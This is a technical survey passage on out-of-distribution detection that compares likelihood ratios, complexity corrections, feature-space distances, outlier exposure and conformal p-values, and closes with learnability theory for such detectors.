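In an earlier attempted fix, Choi and colleagues trained several networks and subtracted the variance of their log densities from the average. They expected the networks to disagree about unfamiliar images, and reported an AUROC of 1.000 for house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the method's results, and Morningstar and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.143.

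### Dividing by a background model

Ren and colleagues tried to cancel the general statistics that dominate the likelihood. They trained a second network of the same design on corrupted copies of the training data, in which a random 10 to 20 per cent of letters or pixel values had been replaced. Corruption destroys the specific patterns but keeps the overall mix of letters or the amount of background. The score is

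$$\log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x)$$

If both networks model the background equally well, its contribution cancels in the difference between their log-likelihoods, leaving the contribution of the specific patterns. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy term also cancels, so the average difference over any foreign distribution depends only on that distribution's divergences from the two models.

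On the bacterial fragments, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755 and was roughly independent of the share of G and C. At the threshold that caught 80 per cent of new bacteria, false alarms fell from 66 to 47 per cent of familiar fragments. That was the best result among the methods Ren and colleagues tried, but a detector that rejects nearly half of its ordinary inputs would be hard to use in a laboratory. The gains on images were much larger, with the AUROC rising from 0.089 to 0.994 for telling digits from clothing and from 0.095 to 0.931 for telling house numbers from photographs. They tuned the method's settings on other foreign data, such as greyscale versions of CIFAR-10.

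Other researchers have not matched these results with flows. Morningstar and colleagues found that the ratio gave almost exactly the same AUROC as the plain density for every unfamiliar dataset they tested against CIFAR-10, so the background network evidently cancelled nothing that affected detection. They suspect that the method suits autoregressive networks, whose log likelihood splits into one term per pixel.

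### Subtracting complexity

The compressor that Serrà and colleagues used to measure complexity can also serve as the background model, with no second network to train. Let $L(x)$ be the compressed size in bits per dimension. Their score is

$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p_\theta(x)}{d} - L(x)$$

and high values indicate a foreign input. A compressor that uses few bits for an image implicitly treats it as probable, so $S$ is a likelihood ratio with the compressor as a general model of images. A house number gets a high density from the network but also a short file, and the two cancel.

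For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.950, and it reached 1.000 for digits, clothing and flat colours. The choice of compressor can greatly affect the result. For Glow trained on clothing and tested on digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with the modern format FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. An operator without digits to test on would not know which compressor to choose.

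Much of the apparent success on CIFAR-100, a hard case where the AUROC was 0.736, comes from distinguishing images the network has trained on from images it has not. Serrà and colleagues compared images from other datasets with the network's training images, and new CIFAR-10 photographs scored 0.618 in the same comparison. With PixelCNN++, new CIFAR-10 photographs scored 0.514 and CIFAR-100 only 0.535.

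### Checking the intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues argue that a high density is misleading only where the model has concentrated it around a low-dimensional set, so their detector checks the dimension as well as the density. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the independent directions in which a small change to the network's normally distributed input appreciably changes the image it produces. They set the threshold for an appreciable change using only the training data. The detector flags an image if its density is low, or if its density is high but its dimension is low.

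They compared this rule with two earlier repairs on the same flows:

| Training images | Foreign images | Density | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio | Density and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.396 | 0.655 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 | 0.951 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.987 |
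| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.099 | 0.996 |

In the last two rows, the plain density already works. Complexity correction and likelihood ratios both make it worse, and the likelihood ratio turns a nearly perfect detector into one that is wrong nine times out of ten. Researchers had often left such easy cases out of their comparisons, and Kamkari and colleagues suggest that the earlier fixes overfitted to the well-known failures. We would expect this trade-off from Zhang and colleagues' theorem, because a correction that favours complex images will miss foreign images that are complex.

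The new rule has two thresholds, and its reported AUROC uses the best pair for each false alarm rate, which nobody can identify without foreign examples. Setting the dimension threshold to zero turns the rule back into the plain density, so by this measure it can never do worse than the density alone. An operator who fixed both thresholds in advance would have no such guarantee. Still, the rise in AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 is too large to be an artefact of choosing thresholds, and diffusion models gave a similar rise, from 0.064 to 0.944. These results support the claim that misleading densities occur around low-dimensional sets.

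Even the baseline varies between studies. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CelebA, the plain density has an AUROC of 0.391 in Kamkari and colleagues' flows, 0.621 in Serrà and colleagues' and 0.914 in Morningstar and colleagues'. Kamkari and colleagues used a simplified, cropped version of the faces. Cropping and shrinking affect how smooth an image is, so they will affect a likelihood that is sensitive to smoothness as much as the subject of the picture does.

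The hardest cases are foreign images that resemble the training data in texture, contrast and complexity. In Morningstar and colleagues' comparison, no method exceeded 0.571 for CIFAR-100 or 0.533 for CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down. An upside-down photograph has the same contrast, the same number of dark pixels and nearly the same compressed size as the original. Correcting for those properties therefore leaves its score almost unchanged, and a detector has to use what the photograph shows to recognise it as unusual.

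## Detectors that avoid estimating the density of raw inputs

Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, advised people with limited data to solve their problem directly, without first solving a more general one. Bishop's rule seems to go against this advice, because it estimates a density for every possible input when a detector only has to decide whether an input is familiar. Researchers have tried to make the task easier by estimating only the boundary of the familiar region. Replacing the raw input with the features that a trained network computes from it has helped far more.

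### Drawing a boundary around most of the data

Suppose we want a region that holds 95 per cent of the data. Many regions do, including almost the whole space, so the usual target is the one with the smallest volume. Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, describe a way to find such regions without estimating a density. For a region $G$ and a density level $\lambda$, the excess mass is

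$$H(G) = P(G) - \lambda\,\mathrm{vol}(G)$$

where $P(G)$ is the probability of landing in $G$, which we can estimate by the share of the sample that falls there. Take $\lambda = 0.1$ per minute for Old Faithful. Adding the interval from 4 to 4.5 minutes to the region changes $H$ by $0.27 - 0.05 = +0.22$, so it belongs in the region. Adding the interval from 2.5 to 3 minutes changes it by $0.037 - 0.05 = -0.013$, so we leave it out. The best region contains exactly the points whose density exceeds $\lambda$. Statisticians call this a level set, and we can adjust $\lambda$ until it holds 95 per cent of the data.

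In practice, we need a manageable way to search among regions. The one-class support vector machine, which Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, proposed, maps each input $x$ to a vector $\Phi(x)$ in a much larger space, chosen so that the dot product of two such vectors equals a kernel $k(x, x')$. It then looks for a flat boundary that separates most of the vectors from the origin:

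$$\min_{w,\,\rho,\,\xi}\;\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\Phi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

The first two terms push the boundary away from the origin, and each $\xi_i$ is a penalty for leaving observation $x_i$ on the wrong side. The number $\nu$ caps the share of the sample that may fall outside, so *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015) describes setting it to 0.05 for a region that should hold 95 per cent. The solution accepts a new input if

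$$\sum_{i=1}^n \gamma_i\,k(x_i, x) \ge \rho$$

where the weights $\gamma_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1.

With a bell-shaped kernel, the left side is a kernel density estimate with unequal weights, up to a constant factor. Observations well inside the region have zero weight. For the 107 eruptions and $\nu = 0.05$, at most five can lie outside the region and at least six have positive weight. With $\nu = 1$, every weight is $1/n$ and the sum is an ordinary kernel estimate. *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* cites a proof by Vert and Vert that, with a suitable bandwidth, the solution approaches the true density capped at a fixed level. The method therefore learns the tail of the density, where the threshold lies, without learning the height of the peaks, which is the kind of unnecessary work Vapnik wanted to avoid.

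### The boundary also gets harder to find as $d$ grows

Rigollet and Vert worked out how much this saving is worth. Suppose a density estimate has a typical error of $\varepsilon$. Thresholding it at $\lambda$ will mostly misplace points whose true density is within about $\varepsilon$ of $\lambda$. Let the volume of those points be of order $\varepsilon^\gamma$, where $\gamma = 1$ if the density crosses the threshold at a steady slope. Each misplaced unit of volume lowers the excess mass by at most about $\varepsilon$, so the total loss is of order $\varepsilon^{1+\gamma}$. Substituting the best typical error for a density of smoothness $s$ gives

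$$n^{-(1+\gamma)s/(2s+d)}$$

The dimension is still in the exponent. With $s = \gamma = 1$, halving the loss takes $2^{(d+2)/2}$ times as many observations, or 64 times in ten dimensions and about $2 \times 10^{15}$ times in 100.

Rigollet and Vert proved that no estimator can beat this rate when $\gamma s \le 1$, even if it avoids estimating a density, and that a thresholded kernel estimate attains it. Because we only need to know which side of the threshold the density is on, it has to be smooth only where its value is close to $\lambda$ and can be very rough elsewhere. *Kernel Estimation of Density Level Sets* derives an exact rate for kernel estimates when the user fixes the region's probability instead of $\lambda$.

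Direct methods were thought to do better than this because, in the related problem of classification, some of them have errors of order $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. Rigollet and Vert argue that the comparison is unfair because the proofs for direct and density-based methods start from different assumptions. A direct method can avoid needing a sample that grows exponentially with dimension if it considers only a limited family of regions. An ellipsoid is described by about $d^2/2$ numbers, so a sample of order $d^2$, or roughly ten million observations for a tiny colour image, is enough to measure the probability of every ellipsoid to a fixed accuracy. But in one dimension an ellipsoid is an interval, and any interval that holds 95 per cent of Old Faithful's eruptions includes the gap between the short and long ones.

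A boundary also doesn't solve the other problem with Bishop's rule. The smallest region that holds 95 per cent of a 100-dimensional bell curve is a ball around the origin, so it includes the origin even though samples almost never fall near it. Volume, like density, also depends on the choice of coordinates.

### Mahalanobis distance

Ellipsoids fit raw photographs poorly, but they may fit a network's features better. An image classifier's second-to-last layer computes a list of numbers called features, and its last layer uses weighted sums of them to produce one score per class, called a logit. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features. Training moves the features of same-class photographs close together, because the last layer can separate classes only with flat boundaries.

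A common detector fits one bell curve to each class in this feature space. If $z$ is the feature vector of a new input, $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features around their class averages, then the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

$$D^2(z) = \min_c\;(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

Large distances count as unfamiliar. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ measures each deviation relative to how much the training features vary in that direction.

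Two features are enough to show the effect. Let one class have its centre at $(0,0)$, with a variance of 1 in each feature and a correlation of 0.8, so that

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad D^2(z) = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 - 1.6\,z_1 z_2}{0.36}$$

The point $(2,2)$ is 2.83 from the centre by ordinary distance and $(1,-1)$ is only 1.41 away, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.4 and 10. The features usually rise and fall together, so a point where one is high and the other low is more unusual. By Mahalanobis distance, about 11 per cent of the class lies beyond $(2,2)$ but only 0.7 per cent lies beyond $(1,-1)$. A threshold of $D^2 = 5.99$, which flags 5 per cent of the class, accepts $(2,2)$ and flags $(1,-1)$. Adding a second class centred at $(4,0)$ with the same covariance would not change either result, since its squared Mahalanobis distances to the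 two points are 40 and 14.4.

$D^2/2$ equals the negative log density of the nearest class's Gaussian, up to an additive constant. The detector is therefore a version of Bishop's rule that uses a parametric density in different coordinates. With 512 features and ten classes, it has about 136,000 parameters, which can be estimated from 50,000 training images. An invertible linear change of the features leaves $D^2$ the same because $\Sigma$ changes with them, but a non-linear change can still alter how the detector ranks inputs.

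### Distance to the nearest training examples

Class clusters need not be elliptical, so another detector drops the bell curves and measures the distance $r$ from $z$ to its $k$-th nearest training example. This also amounts to estimating density. A ball of radius $r$ around $z$ in $m$ dimensions has a volume proportional to $r^m$ and contains $k$ of the $n$ examples, which suggests a density proportional to $k/(n r^m)$. This estimate falls as $r$ grows, so both rank inputs from most to least familiar in the same order. Järve and colleagues make the same point about several popular detectors that are presented as having no connection with density.

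Using learned features instead of raw pixels improves detection substantially. In Järve and colleagues' tests, nearest-neighbour distance between ResNet-18 features distinguished CIFAR-100 photographs from CIFAR-10 ones with an AUROC of 0.897. The likelihood-based methods that Morningstar and colleagues compared reached at most 0.571 on the same task.

Using features probably helps mainly because they vary most in directions that distinguish kinds of object, so the distances between clusters are large compared with the spread within them. The smaller number of dimensions can't be the main reason, since 512 is still far too many for a method that assumes only that the density is smooth.

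Li and colleagues give an example of why detectors need such a coarse description. In it, a training set contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, but the dogs belong to 1,000 breeds and the cats to ten. A model that has learned the frequency of every breed will rate a typical dog as 100 times less probable than a typical cat. Breed is irrelevant to detecting other animals, so a model of just "dog" and "cat" would work better for that purpose. The right level of detail depends on what the user counts as unfamiliar.

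### What a classifier leaves out

Nothing in a classifier's training makes it keep information that its task doesn't require. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified them with 95 per cent accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537. The network could tell cats from trucks without the information that distinguishes cats from dogs. Two inputs with identical features get identical scores from every detector that uses only those features, so a better scoring formula can't separate them.

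The problem is easy to show with only three classes. To find out how much of it remains in realistic networks, Li and colleagues tested two ResNets and two vision transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches), all trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The unfamiliar images were pictures of textures, photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, and images from ImageNet-OOD, whose categories do not overlap with the 1,000.

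For each network and collection, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, then measured its AUROC on held-out images. Real detectors have no labelled unfamiliar images to learn from, so they treat the oracle's remaining error as irreducible. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the harder collections.

Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, in large part because hundreds of irrelevant directions added to the distance, even though the features contained the useful information. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 leading directions, whichever number gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage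 points on average, and for the vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

A detector can't simply drop the irrelevant directions, because which ones are irrelevant depends on the unfamiliar images. For one of the transformers, using the 32 directions that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD images made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs worse. Relative Mahalanobis distance is a way to guess the relevant directions from familiar data alone, by subtracting the distance to a single bell curve fitted to all classes together. It improved detection with ResNets but made little difference, or made detection worse, with the other networks.

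Larger networks trained on more varied data keep more information. Li and colleagues compared 12 networks, the largest of which was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a vision transformer trained on internet-scale data without labels. Even with this network, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD (1 minus the AUROC) was more than 5 per cent.

The word "irreducible" is slightly too strong. A linear oracle can only draw flat boundaries, and a more flexible classifier might separate some images that the oracle confuses, so the true limit could be lower than 5 per cent. The finding about irrelevant directions doesn't depend on this limit, because it comes from comparing the same detector with and without knowledge of the unfamiliar images.

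### Scores based on the classifier's confidence

The cheapest detectors use only the classifier's output. The softmax function converts the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A standard baseline, maximum softmax probability, flags an input if its highest class probability is low. Other versions use the largest logit, the entropy of the probabilities, or the energy score, which depends on

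$$\log\sum_{k=1}^K e^{f_k}$$

The softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.976, and so do logits of 10, 6 and 5. The energy formula gives 5.02 for the first set and 10.02 for the second, so a detector that uses it can treat the first input as less familiar.

All these scores measure how sure the network is of an input's class, so they detect unfamiliar inputs only if the network is unsure about them. But a classifier can be almost certain far from the data, as in Bishop's example of two bell curves. Li and colleagues found the same problem in networks trained on ImageNet, whose confidence on pictures of striped textures was indistinguishable from their confidence on familiar photographs. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar collections, a threshold on maximum softmax probability that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted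 66.5 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and the other scores accepted more than 60 per cent.

A classifier can also be uncertain about familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several categories, so a good classifier should be uncertain about their labels. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC for separating the two sets was about 0.6.

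Language models have the same problem. A BART model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was right 96.3 per cent of the time on the kind of data it was trained on. But detectors based on its confidence scores, when set to accept 95 per cent of familiar sentence pairs, also accepted 95 to 96 per cent of pairs drawn from image captions, which is no better than guessing.

Some researchers try to isolate the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, for instance by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited data about cats and dogs, every plausible model would draw the same boundary between them, yet airplanes would still be unfamiliar. In a small test with three classes, their approximation to this kind of uncertainty became less useful for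 detection as they added training data. The argument is convincing for a fixed, simple model but weaker for large networks, whose predictions can match wherever they have data and still differ elsewhere.

### Training with example outliers

If a classifier is wrongly confident about unfamiliar images, one remedy is to train it not to be. Outlier exposure adds a second collection of images, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}$, and penalises the network for having any preference among the classes on them:

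$$\mathcal{L} = E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x), y) + \alpha\,E_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'), u)$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With ten classes, the ideal output for an outlier gives each class a probability of 10 per cent.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without this penalty, using photographs from 597 other categories as outliers. The penalty improved detection on most of their test collections, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the example outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on images that still belonged to the ten classes but came from another source or had added noise or blur. The network had learned to make less confident predictions on unusual images in general, including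 ones it could otherwise have classified correctly. The penalty is therefore a poor choice for an operator who mostly meets blurred photographs of familiar things.

Another approach gives the network an extra class for "anything else". If training went perfectly, the output for this class would be the probability that an input came from the outlier collection, which ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio. The collection therefore serves as the alternative distribution $q$, and the detector's performance depends on that choice. In one test, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to detect hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than anything in the extra class.

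### Densities fitted to features

Detectors have mostly modeled features with simple distances and bell curves, but the networks that failed on raw images can also model features. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) fitted a version of Glow to the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Every feature vector was first scaled to length 1, because the length mainly reflects the classifier's confidence, and an unusually clear picture of a cat would otherwise look improbable. A density threshold then detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 for Glow on the raw pixels of the same two datasets.

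On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the flow's AUROC for textures was 0.982, compared with 0.904 for ReAct, a confidence score that clips unusually large features. For iNaturalist photographs the flow scored 0.818 and ReAct 0.964, and for a collection of places the flow scored 0.725 and ReAct 0.919. The flow was better than ReAct at detecting images that look very different from photographs of objects, but worse at detecting unfamiliar objects and scenes.

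Järve and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to ResNet-18 features and compared it with leading detectors on the OpenOOD benchmark. The benchmark separates "near" collections, with categories similar to the training data, from "far" ones such as digits and textures. Besides nearest-neighbour and relative Mahalanobis distance, the table includes ViM, which combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data. The last two rows show results for simpler densities fitted to the same features. All figures are AUROCs.

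| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.787 | 0.913 |
| Largest logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.829 | 0.911 |
| Diffusion density | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Single bell curve | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
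| Kernel density | 0.596 | 0.608 | 0.507 | 0.508 |

On CIFAR-10 the diffusion density is competitive with the leading methods, which no density over raw pixels had managed across such a range of collections. On ImageNet-200 it is close to guessing on near collections and does worse than a single bell curve that ignores correlations between features. Järve and colleagues suspect their network was too small to model 200 classes.

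The kernel estimate does badly everywhere, as expected from the number of samples it needs. How much worse it does than nearest-neighbour distance is still surprising, because a kernel estimate with a narrow bandwidth ranks inputs by almost the same distances. The bandwidth or the scaling of the features may explain part of the difference.

### The choice of network matters more than the choice of score

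*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with the same idea on the full ImageNet collection, using the 768 features of a vision transformer and testing against four unfamiliar collections. Without any labels, the diffusion density had an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.925 for nearest-neighbour distance. Also giving the diffusion model the transformer's predicted class raised its average to 0.964, slightly ahead of ViM at 0.962 and Mahalanobis distance at 0.960. Maximum softmax probability scored 0.894.

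These figures probably overstate how well every method works. The transformer was trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection with many more categories, so some of the "unfamiliar" objects may not have been new to it. Li and colleagues found that detection improves sharply when a network's earlier training included the supposedly unfamiliar images.

The diffusion density no longer performed best with other networks. On the features of a convolutional ResNet-50, its average was 0.841 even with predicted classes, compared with 0.892 for ViM. Ding and colleagues suggest that the larger number of features, 2,048, requires a more powerful density model.

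Ding and colleagues isolated the effect of the features by comparing two transformers with the same design, trained without labels on the same ImageNet photographs. MAE had learned to fill in hidden patches of an image, while DINO had learned to give matching outputs for altered copies of the same photograph. With MAE's features, the three label-free detectors they tested averaged between 0.64 and 0.67, and all three were worse than guessing on iNaturalist. With DINO's features, the same detectors averaged between 0.87 and 0.90. Filling in pixels requires fine local detail, which also dominates densities over raw images, whereas matching altered copies encourages a network to discard that detail.

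Features learned from unrelated images can also work poorly. Ding and colleagues fitted a model only to images of healthy tissue, then used it to detect tumours. The AUROC was 0.894 with features from a network trained on tissue images, but 0.613 with features from DINO, which was trained only on everyday photographs.

### Whether a better fit gives better detection

If density in feature space were the right score, a more accurate density should detect better. The evidence points both ways.

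Li and colleagues fitted a mixture of bell curves, one per class, to the features of a ResNet-50, as the Mahalanobis detector does. They then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance matrix step by step towards the identity matrix, which weights every direction equally. At each step, the density of held-out familiar images fell and the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD rose. A likely reason is that the true covariance gives very large weight to directions in which the training features barely vary, whether or not unfamiliar images differ in those directions. In the two-feature example, replacing $\Sigma$ with the identity makes $(2,2)$ stranger than $(1,-1)$, which is an improvement if unfamiliar inputs tend to look like $(2,2)$.

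Cook and colleagues saw a similar pattern during training. Their flow's AUROC fell from 0.961 after the first pass through the data to 0.844 after about a thousand. Detection began to decline while the fit to held-out familiar images was still improving, so ordinary overfitting doesn't fully explain the drop. They responded by training every flow for a single pass, but the best stopping point depended on the unfamiliar collection, which an operator doesn't have.

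Ding and colleagues found the opposite when they trained diffusion models on DINOv2 features, choosing the models' sizes, learning rates and training times at random. The models that fitted held-out familiar features more closely also detected unfamiliar images more accurately. Järve and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, since the diffusion model did better than the cruder densities.

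A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows how a worse fit can either improve or harm detection. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred at 2, each with standard deviation 1. The density model is a third bell curve of the same width with an adjustable centre. Centring it at 0 fits the familiar data perfectly but gives an AUROC of only 0.855, because the model scores a familiar input at $-2$ as just as strange as an unfamiliar one at $+2$. Moving the centre far to the left ruins the fit but raises the AUROC to 0.921, the best possible value, because larger inputs now always count as stranger. Moving it equally far to the right ruins the fit just as much but lowers the AUROC to 0.079, so we can't tell which error helps detection by measuring the fit on held-out familiar data.

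## What a detector can guarantee about inputs it has never seen

A detector can raise a false alarm on a familiar input or miss a foreign one. An operator can collect familiar inputs and measure how often the detector flags them, and so can limit false alarms in any number of dimensions. The operator can't do the same for foreign inputs that haven't arrived yet, so any limit on missed detections has to rest on an assumption about what might arrive.

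### Limiting false alarms with 999 familiar inputs

Suppose an operator has a finished detector and 999 familiar inputs, $X_1, \dots, X_{999}$, that played no part in building it. The operator computes their strangeness scores once, and then gives each new input $x$ a conformal p-value:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of } X_i \text{ that score at least as high as } x}{999 + 1}$$

The detector flags $x$ if $p(x)$ is at most 0.01, that is, when $x$ ranks among the ten strangest of the 1,000 inputs. A familiar input is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/1,000, or exactly 1 per cent. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on this chance for any calibration set, and with 999 inputs and a 1 per cent limit the bounds are equal. Tied scores can only lower the chance of a false alarm.

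The argument doesn't depend on the dimension, the density or the quality of the score. It holds even for the Glow likelihoods that rank house numbers as more familiar than photographs. It also holds for a detector that assigns scores at random, which would flag 1 per cent of familiar inputs and 1 per cent of foreign ones. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes that controlling false alarms often leaves a detector with little power to detect outliers.

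The argument requires the new input to be exchangeable with the other 999, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) adds that the scoring rule must stay fixed and not adapt to the calibration inputs or the new ones. An operator who tunes the detector on the 999 inputs therefore loses the guarantee. The operator also loses it if the camera lens slowly gathers dust, although the extra alarms may then be useful.

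The 1 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. A real operator has one calibration set and keeps using it, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. For continuous scores, the long-run false alarm rate varies between operators with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The rate is above 1 per cent for about 46 per cent of operators, and above 1.5 per cent for about 7 per cent. Flagging only inputs that score higher than the fifth-strangest calibration input would keep the rate below 1 per cent for about 97 per cent of operators, but would miss more foreign inputs. Bates and colleagues construct p-values that give this kind of assurance at every threshold at once.

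*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) explains that the limit also does not apply separately to each kind of familiar input. If 2 per cent of a camera's photographs are taken at night, a detector could flag 40 per cent of those and 0.2 per cent of the rest, and still flag only about 1 per cent overall.

### When detection is learnable

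Any detector that accepts some inputs will miss every foreign input if they are all among the ones it accepts. Only a detector that flags everything avoids this. Zhang and colleagues proved that no single score can even beat a random guess against every foreign distribution. *Per-Sample Gradients Show What Your Generative Model Knows* (2024) explains that testing against every alternative fails because some alternatives are too close to the model's own distribution.

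We might hope to do better by restricting which foreign distributions can occur. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out which restrictions help, extending their 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They start from a collection of possible pairs, each made up of a familiar distribution and a foreign one. An algorithm receives $n$ examples from the familiar distribution only and has to choose a detector. If a share $\alpha$ of later inputs is foreign, the detector's error rate is

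$$R = (1-\alpha)\,P(\text{flag} \mid \text{familiar}) + \alpha\,P(\text{accept} \mid \text{foreign})$$

Detection is learnable if, as $n$ grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error possible for its class of detectors, at a rate that holds for every pair in the collection.

Because the algorithm never learns $\alpha$, this is possible only if one detector can keep both kinds of error as low as each could be on its own. When the distributions overlap, usually no detector can. For example, the second geyser's eruptions all last between 4 and 4.5 minutes, as do some of Old Faithful's. Accepting everything makes no errors on Old Faithful, and flagging that interval makes none on the second geyser, but no rule achieves both. Flagging the interval is the best choice if more than about 21 per cent of eruptions come from the second geyser, but that share can't be learned from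 Old Faithful's record. Fang and colleagues proved that if every pair of distributions is allowed, detection is not learnable for any class with at least two different detectors.

They then assumed that the familiar and foreign supports never overlap. Detection is still not learnable if the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension, can flag any given point and can accept infinitely many points. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. It is generally finite for neural networks of a fixed size. Similar results hold when the AUROC replaces the error rate.

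For detectors built from fully connected networks, detection with separate supports is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, though there are about $10^{7398}$ possible tiny colour images with 256 brightness levels. Learnability guarantees only that the error approaches zero as the training set grows. If the familiar images could be any subset of those, the training set would have to include most of that subset before the error became small.

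A more useful positive result applies when the familiar distribution is one of a finite list. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution on the list, a single detector can be close to the best both on familiar inputs and on every foreign distribution allowed with that familiar distribution. The excess error falls almost as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, and the exponent does not depend on the dimension. However, few operators could write such a list. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

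### A known gap between familiar and foreign inputs

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this theory too pessimistic to explain why detectors often work. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that the required sample size can depend on the distribution, and they allowed every possible detector. Even with these changes, separate supports alone did not guarantee that OOD detection is learnable.

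Their proof compares two cases. In the first, familiar inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. In the second, a tiny interval is missing from that range, and all the foreign inputs sit at one point inside it. A finite sample will probably not reveal the missing interval, so a detector that accepts points it hasn't seen may miss every foreign input in the second case, while one that flags them raises false alarms in the first. No algorithm can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for all such pairs. If 10 per cent of inputs are foreign, this bound is 9 per cent, hardly better than the 10 per cent error from never flagging anything. The example also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, because a class of detectors with a VC dimension of only 1 is enough to handle every pair in it.

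Detection becomes learnable if we know that every foreign input is more than some distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, and that no two familiar inputs are more than $R$ apart. The algorithm accepts an input if it is within $\tau$ of a training example. This rule never misses a foreign input, so the only question is how much data it needs to avoid false alarms. Garov and Chaudhuri divide the familiar region into fewer than

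$$M = \left(\frac{2\sqrt{d}\,R}{\tau}\right)^{d}$$

cubes, each small enough that one training example inside it makes the rule accept the whole cube. A sample somewhat larger than $M$ divided by the permitted error is enough. If $R$ is ten times $\tau$, $M$ is about $10^{18}$ in ten dimensions and $10^{230}$ in 100.

This upper bound doesn't show that any method needs that many. But if the data fill a ball, the rule can't do much better than exponential growth, because covering a ball with balls a tenth as wide takes at least $10^d$ of them. Data near a low-dimensional surface would need far fewer balls.

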